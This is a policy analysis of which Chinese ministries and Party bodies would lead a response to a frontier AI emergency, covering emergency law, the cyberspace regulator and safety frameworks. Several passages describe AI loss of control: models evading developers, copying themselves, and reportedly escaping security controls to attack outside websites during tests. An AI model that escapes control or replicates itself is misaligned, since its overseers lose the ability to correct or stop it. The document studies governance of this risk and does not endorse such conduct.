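# Which Chinese agencies would lead a response to a frontier AI emergency

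## China's emergency system and the kinds of AI emergency it might face

China has no publicly known agency responsible for leading the response to an emergency caused by an advanced AI system. It does have an elaborate system for earthquakes, industrial accidents, epidemics and riots, with a general law, a national plan and a Ministry of Emergency Management (MEM). In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, that China should also build technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). For now, several ministries and Party offices each hold part of the authority over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which of them would take charge depends partly on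 the rules for all Chinese emergencies and partly on the kind of AI failure.

### How Party and state fit together

The Party makes decisions and the state carries them out. The State Council, the cabinet led by the premier, oversees the ministries. The Party's highest decision-making body is the Politburo Standing Committee, which had seven members in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*. At every level of government, the heads of state bodies are also senior Party officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Political System in Charts*, and the premier sits on the Standing Committee.

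Party commissions sit between the top leaders and the ministries. Each is a committee of senior Party leaders that sets policy across several ministries. According to *The CCP's nerve center*, by the Berlin research institute MERICS, a commission usually has a chair, who is normally the highest-ranking official in the group, a director who manages it, and representatives of the Party and state bodies with a stake in the subject. "Leading small group" is an older name for much the same thing. *Xi's Signature Governance Innovation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 39 such bodies at the national level in mid-2015, 18 under the Party and 21 under the State Council.

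A commission's office does its daily work and may sit inside a ministry or be the same organisation as a state regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has housed the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission since 2023. The same staff can thus write a regulation under their state name and prepare papers for Party leaders under their Party name. In Chinese documents, a task assigned to the "Central Cyberspace Affairs Office" is therefore assigned to the CAC.

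In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan maps these pairings for AI. He writes that the ministries, the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency) have issued almost all of China's AI regulations, while the bodies above them give political direction and approval and usually stay out of the detail. In an emergency, the people with technical knowledge would probably be one level below those with the power to decide.

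### What a lead agency can and cannot do

Each familiar type of emergency has a lead agency (牵头部门), which convenes the other agencies, gathers their reports and answers to the leadership for that type of event. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 (the National Plan), whose main content appears in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, has ministries "organise, coordinate and guide" emergency work in their own fields. The National Health Commission, for example, does this for disease outbreaks. A lead agency also settles the details of its specialised plan with the Ministry of Emergency Management (MEM) before the plan goes up for approval. It keeps whatever legal powers it already has over the companies it regulates.

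A lead agency cannot command another ministry. That power belongs to a national command, a temporary body that the central leadership sets up to direct the response to one emergency. Under Article 20 of the Emergency Response Law (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024), a command's orders carry the same force as those of the government that created it. A lead agency can call the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) to a meeting and ask for data on a telecoms network, but if the MIIT disagrees about what to do, the lead agency must persuade it or take the dispute to a higher authority.

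Under the equal-rank rule, a general feature of Chinese administration, bodies of the same rank cannot give each other binding orders. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Appendix A* explains that a province has the same rank as a central ministry. So a ministry cannot simply instruct the government of Zhejiang province, where the AI company DeepSeek has its headquarters. The Emergency Response Law softens this a little. Where a law or administrative regulation puts a State Council department in charge of an emergency, local governments must cooperate and provide the necessary support, which is a weaker duty than obedience.

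When agencies of equal rank disagree, someone who outranks them has to settle it, and that is much of a commission chair's job. China Data Lab's *How China's State Council Coordinates Policy* found that coordinating groups were better at promoting new policies when their leader ranked higher in the Party, and worse when agencies competed more. The study covers ordinary policymaking. It seems reasonable to expect the same in a crisis, when agencies have less time to settle disputes among themselves, but nobody has tested this for AI.

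### Fragmented authoritarianism

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the classic account of this arrangement in a 1988 study, to which Brødsgaard traces the term "fragmented authoritarianism". Lieberthal restated the argument in the introduction to *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton 1992). In this model, authority is fragmented below the very top. Because of the rank system and the division of functions, a project often needs the consent of many bodies, none of which has authority over the others. Each can in effect veto the project, so they bargain. The reforms of the 1980s strengthened this pattern by giving localities their own money and making it safer for officials to argue for proposals that might be rejected. Lieberthal also wrote that bureaucratic boundaries fade at the top, and that nobody seriously questioned the leaders'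 right to decide as they saw fit. In an emergency, the model predicts slow coordination between ministries and much faster action once the matter reaches someone above them.

Lieberthal acknowledged that the evidence for the model came overwhelmingly from the economic ministries, and much of it from large investment projects. The 1992 volume's chapters on education, personnel and the military report much less bargaining, which seems to require tangible resources to compete for and instructions loose enough to dispute. No scholar had enough access to the police and intelligence services to say much about them, and those services would matter in an AI emergency. A crisis has no investment budget to divide, which counts against applying the model here. But China's instructions for AI emergencies remain loose as long as no public text names a lead agency, which counts in favor of applying it.

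It is unclear whether Xi has made this system less fragmented. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, examined one of his signature policies, the drive to merge military and civilian industry. In January 2017 Xi set up a commission for it and chaired it himself. His predecessor's government had failed to create any body linking the government and the military on the subject. Even so, the NDRC, the military and the agency that supervises state-owned firms appeared to have different goals, and Lim concluded that the evidence could not show whether the old dispersal of authority had ended. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* describes a more coherent system, but it covers foreign policy.

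The closest test in AI supports the older view. In 2024 Chinese officials debated whether to create an AI safety institute like those in Britain and the United States. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed over who would run it, in a debate that lasted through late summer and autumn. The result, in February 2025, was the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) points out that this design spared the government from choosing among institutions with overlapping claims. In October 2025 the association still had no dedicated staff or budget. Because there was no crisis at the time, the episode is weak evidence of how quickly agencies would act in one, but it does show that rival institutions claimed the same new task.

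### What outsiders cannot see

Much of the relevant decision-making is secret. The Party has never published an official list of its central coordinating bodies, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*. Sheehan reports that the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared. It never announced this, and he could not confirm how the coordination works. He also warns that turf wars are very hard to interpret from outside. A classified AI emergency plan that assigns a lead agency could exist.

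Claims about who would lead therefore differ in strength. Those based on a published law or plan, or on officials' public actions, are stated plainly. Others are inferred from rank, precedent or an analyst's contacts, and are marked by words such as "probably" and "would likely" or by the name of the analyst who drew the inference.

### The four phases of emergency work

China's legislature passed the Emergency Response Law in 2007 and revised it in June 2024, and the new version took effect that November. The law covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society and need emergency measures. It sorts them into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and "social security" events, which include terrorism, crime and unrest. The type of event largely determines which agency leads the response.

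Emergency work then runs through four phases:

- **Prevention and preparedness.** Governments write plans, hold drills and survey hazards. Every organisation must look for dangers on its own premises and report possible emergencies to the local authorities.
- **Monitoring and warning.** Agencies collect signs of trouble and, for the types of event that allow it, governments issue warnings on a four-colour scale that runs from blue up to red.
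- **Response and rescue.** Governments evacuate people, seal off dangerous places and restore power and communications. The response itself has four levels.
- **Recovery and reconstruction.** The government in charge ends the emergency measures, assesses the damage, finds out what happened and reports to the level above.

This scheme suits emergencies with a clear location. The county government where the disaster strikes acts first and calls on higher levels when it cannot cope. An AI model can run on servers in several provinces, or abroad, while doing damage somewhere else, so it is not obvious which county would be responsible. When an event crosses boundaries, the law gives responsibility to the next government up that the affected areas share. For a fault in a widely used model, that would probably be the central government from the first day.

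In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, applied the four phases to AI in an emergency response guide for companies that provide generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues report that the guide sorts incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automated real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs. They want to strengthen the first two phases further by requiring developers to commit in advance to tests for dangerous abilities, with fixed safeguards for each result. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. Their proposal is meant to prevent emergencies, which is a separate problem from who would command a response if prevention failed.

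### Three kinds of AI emergency

Neither the law nor the National Plan defines an AI emergency. The law mentions AI only once, as a tool for emergency workers, while the National Plan lists AI safety among the things to monitor. Here, an AI emergency means a sudden event, caused or driven by an AI system, that does or threatens serious harm to society and calls for government action. This definition is adapted from the law's general one. It is broader than what Zhang and colleagues call an AI catastrophe, which involves at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. A government would want to act well before harm reached that scale. The three kinds of AI emergency below are treated separately because they fit the existing emergency categories differently.

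In **an AI-run cyberattack on critical infrastructure**, an AI system does most of the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses in a power grid, a payment network or a hospital system. Of the three kinds of emergency, this is the closest to something China already prepares for, because the National Plan classes cybersecurity incidents as accidents. Zhang and colleagues cite a November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute. The academy tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models.

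**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts against its developer's instructions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model evades its makers, gathers resources on its own and copies itself. No existing category of emergency was written with this in mind, but TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, added preventing loss of control to the principles of their AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to replicate themselves, though it did not publish the results. Loss of control can overlap with a cyberattack, since a model that has escaped its developer's control might well break into other networks to find computing power. The National Plan allows for events that overlap or set off others and asks officials to handle them together, but two agencies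 could still classify the same intrusion differently, each treating it as the kind of emergency it normally handles.

**A pathogen made with AI help** is a disease agent that a person produces or alters using a model's advice, without the AI system itself acting in the world. The Governance Framework lists biological weapons among the risks. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025, sets a "red line" at models that make harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. Crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release, but the framework is voluntary. For the state, an outbreak is a public health event whatever its origin, and a deliberate release is also a crime. The first sign would probably be patients in hospitals, and investigators might take weeks to find out that a chatbot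 had been involved.

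## What the National Emergency Response Plan says about AI and who leads

The National Plan comes closest of any document to settling who leads. It covers every kind of emergency and names central agencies for several of them. It mentions AI safety once, in a list of things for officials to monitor, and gives no agency the lead on it. The nearest category with a lead agency is cybersecurity, under the CAC. Chinese leaders have since called several times for an AI emergency response system, but as far as published documents show, they had not named an agency to run it by the end of November 2026.

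The Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the Plan, the first new version in nearly twenty years, according to a newsletter from Peking University's urban governance institute. Ministries write specialised plans for particular dangers and provinces write their own general plans, both modelled on the National Plan. In the same newsletter, Zhong Kaibin, an emergency management scholar at the Central Party School, described the National Plan as the lever for revising all the others. If it had named a lead for AI, the lower plans would probably have done the same.

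State media released what they called the Plan's main content (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). The full Plan may contain more, so any claim that it omits something applies only to the published text.

### Four classes of emergency and five named leads

Section 1.3 of the Plan uses the same four classes of emergency as the Emergency Response Law. It classes cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents as accidents, along with factory explosions, oil spills at sea, nuclear accidents and fires. Terrorism is a social security event, so a cyberattack on a power grid could belong to both classes. The Plan leaves the classification to case-by-case analysis.

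The choice of class affects whether officials can use the four-colour warnings, which apply to foreseeable natural disasters, accidents and public health events, but not to social security events. They could issue one for an AI-run attack if they called it a cyber incident, but not if they called it terrorism.

Section 2.1 then names the agencies. One of them is the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police.

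| Agency | What it leads on | Class of emergency |
|---|---|---|
| MPS | Major social security emergencies | Social security |
| National Health Commission | Health emergencies | Public health |
| MEM | Work safety accidents and natural disasters | Accidents, natural disasters |
| Ministry of Ecology and Environment | Environmental emergencies | Accidents |
| CAC, under its Party name | Cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents | Accidents |

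The CAC, the MEM and the environment ministry each lead the response to different kinds of accidents, so classifying an AI failure as an accident does not settle which of them would lead.

The list is incomplete. Its opening phrase means "among them", and it has no separate entry for nuclear accidents or financial shocks, although both appear in section 1.3. The Plan leaves each agency's exact duties to the specialised plans. AI's absence from section 2.1 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a specialised plan could assign duties for AI emergencies, though no such plan is public.

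The published text does not mention MOST or the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service, though both would matter in an AI emergency. Secrecy may explain the absence of the MSS. The absence of MOST is harder to explain, since the Plan has a passage on scientific and technical support for emergency work. The MIIT has only supporting roles, which are to build specialist response teams, help stockpile supplies and keep emergency communications running. The NDRC's tasks are supplies and electricity. Any of these bodies could still sit on a national command, whose members come from the relevant Party, government and military departments and from the localities.

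### AI safety as something to monitor

The plan mentions AI once, in section 3.2.1, which tells all localities and departments to improve their monitoring networks and share what they find, so that they can spot early signs of an emergency and propose warnings. The subjects to monitor include weather, earthquakes, infectious disease, food safety, financial anomalies, network data security and, last, AI safety. The Chinese word translated as "safety" (安全) also means security, so the item could cover anything from a stolen model to one that has escaped its developer's control.

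The listing of AI in the plan shows that the drafters thought it could set off an emergency, but gives little indication of how large an emergency they had in mind. Zhang and colleagues take its place next to earthquakes and infectious disease as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The list also includes crop pests, so it is weak evidence for that conclusion.

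Network data security, the item next to AI safety in the monitoring list, also appears in section 1.3 as a type of accident and in section 2.1, where the CAC has the lead. AI safety appears only in the monitoring list. Perhaps the agencies had not agreed on which of them should be responsible for it, or perhaps the drafters assumed that any AI emergency would fall under one of the existing types. The published text is consistent with both explanations, and the second leaves open which type would apply.

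### Whether an AI emergency counts as a cyber incident

One reading is that an AI emergency is a kind of cybersecurity incident, and so the CAC leads. The best support for it is the CAC's own definition. In 2025 the agency issued rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, and Huanqiu, a state-run news site, carried its answers to questions about them. An incident has two elements:

- **A cause.** The definition covers human causes, attacks, vulnerabilities, software or hardware faults, and events beyond anyone's control.
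- **A harm.** The event must damage networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, with a negative effect on the state, society or the economy.

AI failures easily meet the test of cause, since a misbehaving model is at least arguably a software fault. The test of harm is narrower. A model that breaks into a payment network meets it, and a model that copies itself onto someone else's servers probably does too, because it has compromised those servers. A chatbot that helps a person grow a dangerous virus does not meet it, since every network involved worked as intended.

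Standards and legislation also treat AI risk as a cybersecurity matter. The ten incident categories in TC260's emergency guide for generative AI come from GB/T 20986-2023, an existing national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents, as Zhang and colleagues note. In October 2025, the legislature added AI risk to the Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 of the amended law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening AI risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, as Huanqiu reported. The article does not assign this task to a particular department. The same sentence also commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure.

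The Plan lists AI safety separately from network data security, which suggests that neither is part of the other. That is only weak evidence against this reading, because the same list separates forests, grasslands and deserts, and a single national administration looks after all three.

### Whether the lead follows the harm

On the other reading, AI is only the cause, and the agency that handles the resulting type of damage leads. The health commission would lead on an outbreak, the MEM on an explosion at a chemical plant and the MPS on a terrorist attack, regardless of the AI model's role. Section 2.1 largely works this way, and section 3.2.1 gives AI monitoring to every department, which fits with each handling AI in its own field. The State Council meeting that Premier Li Qiang chaired on 16 October 2026 also fits this reading. It called for stronger risk assessment and for AI measures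 tailored by industry, category and grade, according to 联合早报's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*.

This reading is hard to apply to an emergency that has not yet done any damage. Suppose a laboratory finds that a model has been disobeying its instructions and may have copied itself to outside computers. The Plan would apply, because it covers events that "may cause" serious harm. But until someone can tell whether the harm will affect hospitals, banks or nothing at all, there is no basis for choosing a lead agency.

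The Plan also departs from the principle in the case closest to AI, cyber incidents, which it defines by the systems they damage. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers and harms patients, the CAC still handles the cyber incident, and the health commission deals with the patients.

For an attack on a network, both readings point to the CAC. They differ on a pathogen, where the health commission has a clear claim to lead and the CAC has almost none. Loss of control is an intermediate case. The CAC has a claim once the model reaches someone else's systems, while an agency whose claim depends on visible damage has to wait until the damage appears. The CAC is therefore more likely to lead in the early hours of any emergency that starts inside a computer. This is an inference from the text, since no published rule assigns such cases to the CAC.

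### The 2017 cybersecurity incident plan

If officials treated an AI emergency as a cyber incident, they would turn to the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Response Plan, which the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office issued in 2017. Under the plan, that office coordinates the response and answers to the Party's leading small group for cybersecurity, now the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The MIIT, the MPS and the state secrecy bureau handle their own parts of the response, and an emergency office inside the CAC does the daily work. For the most serious incidents, the plan provides for a national command dedicated to cybersecurity.

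The 2017 plan is thus consistent with section 2.1 on who leads. It also gives the CAC a set of response levels with steps to take at each, which the CAC lacks for AI as such. Its incident categories include malicious programs, network attacks, equipment faults and "other" incidents. The plan predates today's large language models, and a model that acts against its developer's instructions would fall under "other" unless it had also carried out an attack.

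No revised version of the cybersecurity plan appears to be public, though one may be on the way. In 2026 the Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau told the city's departments that a new national round of plan revisions had begun. The departments had until the end of March to assess every specialised plan more than two years old, and until the end of the year to revise any plan that needed it or whose lead department had changed. The notice does not mention the cybersecurity plan, and Shanghai's deadlines do not bind the CAC. Still, the plan is nine years old, so it is an obvious candidate for revision, and a new version would be a natural place to mention AI.

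### Why the province goes first

Under the Plan, the authorities where an event happens command the response first. Section 3.3.3 divides events into four grades. Counties command the response to ordinary events and cities to relatively large ones. For major and especially major events, the provincial Party committee and government command "in principle". All rescue teams and equipment that enter the scene then come under a single on-site command. Provincial command makes sense for a flood or a mine collapse, because provincial leaders know the area and already control the local police, hospitals and roads.

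For a widely used AI model, "where it happens" has at least three possible meanings. Suppose a company in Zhejiang develops a model, a data centre in Guizhou runs it, and the model disables hospital systems in Sichuan. The engineers who understand the model would be in Zhejiang, the machines in Guizhou and the patients in Sichuan. The Plan allows the three provinces to respond jointly, which would be slow if they disagreed. It also allows command to pass up to the central government, but does not say which central agency would then act.

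The location is even harder to pin down when a model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it) are published, because anyone can then run a copy. Government policy favours publishing weights. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) emphasises the value of a flourishing open-source AI ecosystem. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a province would not affect most of the copies by closing a data centre within its borders.

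The province-first rule would still be of some use, because local officials can do necessary work before Beijing has chosen a lead, such as sending police to the data centre, keeping the hospitals open and questioning the company's staff. The Plan also requires the organisation involved to act at once to contain the event and report truthfully to the local authorities. The province-first rule is much less suited to deciding whether to withdraw a model nationwide.

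### Raising the response level and creating a national command

Two provisions let the central leadership bypass the province-first rule. Under the first, an existing national command can take over "when necessary", or the Party centre and the State Council can approve a new one. The leadership then appoints a senior official to head the command, which coordinates the regions and departments, decides on requests from local leaders, and refers important matters to the Party centre and the State Council. Nothing in the plan's text prevents the leadership from setting up a command for AI.

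The choice of lead agency would still matter under a national command. Under section 2.1, the departments responsible for a field also handle coordination for the relevant command. For a cyber emergency, that would be the CAC. For an AI emergency outside the existing categories, the leadership would have to decide which ministry's staff should prepare the meetings, collect the reports and draft the orders. When the central government runs the response, either the national command releases information or the Central Propaganda Department does so together with the lead department, and the first press conference should normally be held within 24 hours. Without an agreed lead, officials would also have to decide who speaks while still working out what had happened.

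The other provision, in section 3.3.2, seems well suited to AI. It directs officials to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and outside normal experience. An official who feared that a model was out of control could cite this clause to justify acting before the damage was clear. That protection is useful because the Plan also holds officials responsible for how they handle an emergency.

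The clause is hard to apply to AI because the Plan leaves the conditions for each response level to the specialised plans, and there is no published plan for AI. Officials therefore have no starting level to raise. They could borrow the levels in the 2017 cybersecurity plan, which the CAC would be responsible for raising. The CAC could then quickly escalate a loss-of-control event that it accepted as a cyber incident, but if no agency accepted responsibility for the event, someone would first have to be willing to start a response.

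### From the Politburo session to late 2026

The political mandate for an AI emergency system came two months after the Plan, at a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025. According to the official report, as reprinted by 陕西师范大学附属中学 (2025), a secondary school attached to Shaanxi Normal University, Xi called for the emergency system, better institutions and mechanisms for regulating AI, and faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules. He named no agency for any of it. Politburo study sessions set direction and ministries normally work out the details later, so the omission alone means little.

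The State Council's information office published a white paper on national security less than three weeks later, on 12 May. Xinhua carried the text, which has a section on putting political security first. Zhang and colleagues quote the white paper's aim of "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for emerging technologies such as AI. That passage also sets a goal without assigning it to anyone.

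More than a year later, several agencies were still describing this task as unfinished. In a summer 2026 round-up of ministries' press conferences, CCTV News listed the NDRC's next steps on AI, including faster progress on an AI law and a sound system of monitoring, warning and emergency response. This is the clearest public sign that an agency counts the system among its own tasks, but the NDRC is a planning body, and it promised to help build the system, not to command it.

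In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out his own view in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine tied to the CAC. According to 世界新聞網's *中國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, he listed six threats from AI, including increasingly automated cyberattacks and hostile propaganda. He called for a mechanism for cooperation between departments and a platform to supervise AI safety. The standard phrase he used for the mechanism means both "establish" and "improve", so some version may already exist. Even so, his article makes it seem unlikely that the agencies have already settled their division of labour and simply not published it.

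On 9 October 2026 the financial news outlet Yicai reported new opinions from the Central Committee and the State Council on developing advanced industries. The document's wording on an emergency system for AI is identical to what Xi had used eighteen months earlier. Either the ministries are building the system through unpublished documents, or they have not agreed on who should run it. Sheehan's account of the earlier contest over an AI safety institute makes disagreement plausible, but it is not evidence about this case.

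Emergency planners have written about AI mainly as a tool. The five-year plan for the emergency system, covering 2026 to 2030, came out in June 2026, and the Securities Times headline about it focused on computing power for emergency management.

### The AI law that does not yet exist

China has no national law devoted to AI, as Caixin confirmed on 4 November 2026, the day after an NDRC press conference. Caixin also reported that the government would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan already included comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI, according to a digest by the law firm Jincheng Tongda. Neither source gives a date for a draft or names the department that would enforce the law.

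An AI law that named a lead agency would trigger local governments' duty to cooperate under the Emergency Response Law. This would give the agency a stronger claim to the provinces' cooperation than a speech, policy opinion or guideline could. A revised cybersecurity plan could name a lead sooner, but it would not by itself have the force of law.

The newest proposed rules place the burden on companies. On 27 November, 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reported that the National Data Administration was seeking comments on draft rules for data used in AI. Companies would have to set up emergency handling mechanisms and channels for user complaints, and those that took reasonable precautions could face reduced liability. The report does not mention an agency that would take over if a company's emergency measures failed.

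## The Cyberspace Administration as the likely lead agency

If the leadership had to hand an AI emergency to an existing agency, it would probably choose the CAC. The agency already leads on cybersecurity incidents under the National Plan, and it has been the main author of China's binding AI rules. It is also close to the top leadership, because it serves as the office of a Party commission whose chair, by all accounts, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee. But most of its work is controlling what people publish online. It has shown little ability to test models for dangerous capabilities, and it has no authority over the hospitals, laboratories and power stations where an AI emergency could do physical harm.

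### One office with two names

Xi set up a Party leading group for cyberspace in 2014 to consolidate the Party's direct control of the internet, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say*. In March 2018 the leadership upgraded the group to a commission, which gave the cyberspace authorities more resources and bureaucratic power, according to *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* from Stanford University's DigiChina project. The same reform moved CNCERT, a technical team for computer emergencies, from the industry ministry (MIIT) to the CAC, as the US-China Business Council (2021) noted.

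The 2018 reform also placed the CAC among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee, but the State Council still appoints its deputy directors under the agency's state name. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) reported the latest change in September, when Zhang Yongjun replaced Niu Yibing. The director, Zhuang Rongwen, heads both the Party office and the state office and is also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department.

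The CAC's Party name would probably help it most in an emergency, because it lets the CAC invite ministries to a meeting on the commission's behalf. A ministry would probably find that harder to ignore than a request from an equal. The CAC would still have to persuade the ministries, since it has the same rank as they do. Sheehan places the CAC and the NDRC slightly above the other agencies on AI, but he is describing their influence, which does not settle a dispute the way rank does.

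Zhuang's propaganda post could also matter, because the Propaganda Department and the lead agency may have to release information together. If the CAC led, Zhuang would hold a senior post in both, which should make it quicker to agree on a statement. It might also mean that none of the officials involved had a strong reason to argue for publishing bad news.

### The line to Cai Qi

Xi originally chaired the cyberspace commission. In March 2024 the South China Morning Post, citing three unnamed officials, reported that he had handed the post to Cai Qi. One of the officials dated the handover to the first half of 2023. The Party never announced the change. It normally reveals such appointments in official reports of meetings, but the newspaper found that it had not done so for this commission or for the new one on science and technology. A cybersecurity meeting in July 2023 gives the claim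 some support, because Cai was the most senior official there and read out a directive from Xi. In 2026, Sheehan also named Cai as the chair.

Cai ranked fifth on the Standing Committee at the time of the report, and he is both Xi's chief of staff and the most senior member of the Party's secretariat. A CAC official who was worried about a model could therefore reach Xi through only Zhuang and Cai, a shorter route than most regulators have. But Cai's responsibilities centre on ideology and personnel, and one of the newspaper's sources said most of the commission's work was spreading the Party's messages on internet platforms. The route was built for political trouble online, and it is unclear how well it would work for a technical warning.

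### How a company registers an AI service

The CAC has regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. Other agencies sign these rules too, including the MIIT and, since mid-2023, the NDRC, whose name now comes second on the important ones. For an emergency, the most useful product of all this rule-making is a register of AI services. It rests on interim measures for generative AI that took effect in August 2023, and covers services offered to the public in China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that takes in almost any general chatbot. Registration works roughly as follows:

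1. The provider assesses its own service or hires an outside assessor. A technical document that TC260 issued in early 2024, and turned into a national standard the following year, sets the tests. Staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They must also put at least 1,000 questions to the model, drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must pass.
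2. The provider tests refusals separately. The model has to decline at least 95% of the questions that it ought to decline, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The second limit stops a company from passing by building a model that refuses to discuss anything.
3. The provider applies to the cyberspace office of its province. It submits the assessment report, the user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
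4. The provincial office reviews the file, tries the model out and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing for a decision.

The test questions cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The 2024 document also tells providers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no tests for these.

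The register has grown to more than 1,300 generative AI services with over 5 billion registered accounts, according to a December 2026 article by Zhuang in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. If one of these services started causing harm, the CAC would know which company ran it, which provincial office had handled its registration and what the company had claimed about its safety. No other agency is known to have comparable records.

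The file covers only what companies have released to the public, however. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company or university develops and uses without offering them to the public. This is a serious gap for loss of control, because a model may well misbehave first inside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI reported that some of their models had escaped security controls and attacked outside websites (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Some of those escapes happened during safety tests. If the same thing happened at a Chinese company before a model's release, the CAC might have no file on the model. The register would also be of little help with copies of an open-weight model on private machines.

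### TC260, its AI working group and CNCERT

Two bodies under the CAC, TC260 and CNCERT, do much of its technical work. TC260 can write standards quickly. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), it published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and, four months later, had a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force within a year. But labelling is close to the CAC's traditional work, and a standard for detecting self-replication would be much harder to write.

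That harder work is likely to fall to TC260's new AI safety working group, known as WG9. Sheehan reports that it is leading many of the latest standards, and he expects it to become central to how the Party-state understands frontier AI risks. WG9 has no role in responding to emergencies, so it would be useful in one mainly for its contacts. TC260 wrote the second version of the framework with help from the country's most influential government-linked technical institutes, as well as research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The CAC could probably call the same people in a crisis. Some of them would work for the company whose model had failed, so they would know the most about the model but would also have the most to lose.

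CNCERT is the closest thing the CAC has to an operational arm for cyber incidents. Its expertise in networks and cyberattacks would be useful if a model broke into a payment system, but the developer's engineers would be much better at working out why the model did so.

### Framework 2.0 on loss of control and weapons

TC260 and CNCERT published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, under the CAC's guidance. The framework is not binding, but it shows which dangers the CAC's experts were willing to put in writing.

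The 2024 version had already raised the possibility that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could happen through a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in the system's intelligence, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The proposed safeguards include keeping the final decision with humans at critical stages, and "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Developers would build these features, but in an emergency someone would also need the authority to order a reluctant developer to use them.

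The framework's drafters noted that broad training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some AI systems have tools that retrieve more. They warned that extremists or terrorists could use such systems to design, make and use these weapons. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes this warning at length. One remedy the drafters proposed is to keep sensitive data out of training. They offered much less on open-weight models, where they called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer found this remedy unsatisfying.

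The framework lists nearly thirty risks, from unemployment to bioterrorism, so a risk's inclusion does not show that the CAC considers it urgent. The framework also asks sector regulators to adapt its grading system to their own fields. This suits a division of labour in which the CAC coordinates standards across sectors and its experts write the common vocabulary, while authorities such as those for health and energy command the response to emergencies in their own fields.

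There may already be a newer version. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo reported that China presented a Framework 3.0 in September 2026, with special attention to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It mentioned excessive permissions, malicious instructions and leaked credentials as risks. These are mostly familiar security problems, so if the report is accurate, the new version would strengthen the CAC's claim to lead in emergencies that look like cyberattacks more than in other emergencies.

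### Wang Lihong's warning

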